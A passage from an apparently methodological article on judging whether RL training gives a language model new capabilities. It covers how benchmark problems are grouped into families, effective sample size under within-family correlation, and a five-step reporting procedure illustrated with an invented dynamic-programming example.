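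The approach is still mostly a hope, because features like those Du and colleagues studied do not reliably distinguish one way of solving an equation from another. Until they do, a judge can do reasonably well by choosing the groups for a purpose and using results from other runs to check that each group's members behave alike.

### What goes into a family, and how often

A boundary determines which problems belong to a family but not how often each kind appears in the test. Park and colleagues found that the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles produces some kinds far more often than others. The generator builds a random expression and keeps it if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. The sum of four numbers can arise from 120 different expressions, while A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) arises from only one. The limit on the result also makes multiplication and division each about a tenth as likely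 to appear as addition or subtraction. The average score on such a test therefore mostly measures addition, and a model could learn nearly every pattern with division without raising the score much.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a pattern first and then look for numbers that fit it, so that all patterns appear about equally often. A judge who cares about the puzzles people actually meet should instead keep the frequencies found in practice. Either way, the rule that defines a family should state how often each pattern appears.

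### How many independent results a benchmark holds

Grouping also affects how much evidence a benchmark provides. If training fixes one step that 20 problems share, all 20 may become solvable together, which is far weaker evidence than 20 unrelated successes.

The within-family correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are inside a family. It is 0 if problems in the same family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all change together. For n problems in families of m each, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent problems by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each result is correlated with m − 1 others. The benchmark is therefore worth

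effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. For 100 problems in five families of 20, with ρ = 0.5, this is 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 9.5.

If a model solves 60 of 100 independent problems, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, but with an effective sample size of 9.5, it grows to about 31 points.

| Benchmark | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
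| 100 problems, 5 families of 20 | 0.1 | 34 |
| 100 problems, 5 families of 20 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 problems, 5 families of 200 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 problems, 50 families of 2 | 0.5 | 67 |

Writing ten times as many problems from the same five families barely increases the benchmark's effective sample size, while spreading the original 100 over 50 families multiplies it by seven. This matters for generated benchmarks, which can easily be made any size. In the competitive-programming part of DELTA, Sun and colleagues start each family from five to seven problems that use a particular algorithm. A language model then rewrites the story around each problem while keeping the solution, producing about 500 problems per family. If a family has six originals and ρ is 0.5 among the versions of each, its 500 problems are equivalent to about 12 independent ones.

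The relevant correlation is between changes, where a change is the RL model's result on a problem minus the base model's. Problems in a family may be equally hard for both models and still have independent changes. Whether the correction is needed also depends on the claim. A judge who claims only that the RL model solves more of these 100 problems does not need it, because the list is fixed and chance enters only through the sampled answers. The judge does need it to claim that the model has improved at tasks of this sort, because that claim covers families outside the test.

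Five families are too few to estimate ρ accurately, so it is simpler to calculate each family's gain and treat the five gains as the data.

### A reporting procedure

These points lead to five steps.

1. Fix the unit, the rule for passing it, the sampling budget and the list of groups before looking at any results of the training. Fix one finer and one coarser grouping at the same time.
2. Count the problems that only the RL model solved and those that only the base model solved, for every group as well as in total.
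3. Apply the same rule to the finer and the coarser grouping.
4. Calculate the uncertainty from differences between families, not between problems.
5. State the level at which the verdict holds, and the nearest level at which it fails.

An invented example shows why the extra groupings are worth using. A benchmark has 100 programming problems, 20 for each of five techniques. Each technique has four templates with five problems each. The finer grouping is by template, and the coarser grouping puts all 100 problems together. A model passes a group if it solves at least half of the group's problems, with up to 256 attempts at each.

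| Technique | Base model solved | RL model solved | Only RL model | Only base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Graph search | 15 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| String matching | 14 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Geometry | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Dynamic programming | 4 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 74 | 17 | 6 |

Dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it, goes from 4 problems to 16 and passes for the first time. At the planned level, one family counts as new.

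The coarser grouping reverses the verdict. The base model solved 63 of the 100 problems before the training, so it had already passed "programming", and the training added no new capability by this grouping.

The finer grouping narrows it. These are the four dynamic-programming templates:

| Template | Base model solved | RL model solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing items under a weight limit | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | New |
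| Fewest edits between two words | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | New |
| Counting paths through a grid | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Not new |
| Best order for multiplying matrices | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Still fails |

The base model could already use dynamic programming on grids, and the RL model still fails to use it reliably on matrices. "The model learned dynamic programming" is therefore wrong in two ways, even though the family passed under a rule fixed in advance.

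The uncertainty also depends on the unit. When we count by problem, the overall gain looks real, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if each of those problems were equally likely to go either way. When we count by technique, the net gains are 0, 1, −1, −1 and 12 problems. They average 2.2, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 9, so the result gives no good reason to expect a gain on a sixth technique.

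The judge examined 20 templates, and the two that counted as new have only five problems each. Before publishing, the judge should write new problems from both templates and sample both models on them. If the difference remains, the report could read: "Within 256 attempts per problem, RL made two kinds of dynamic-programming problem solvable, packing and word editing. Dynamic programming as a whole is not a new capability, and there is no clear evidence of improvement on other techniques."
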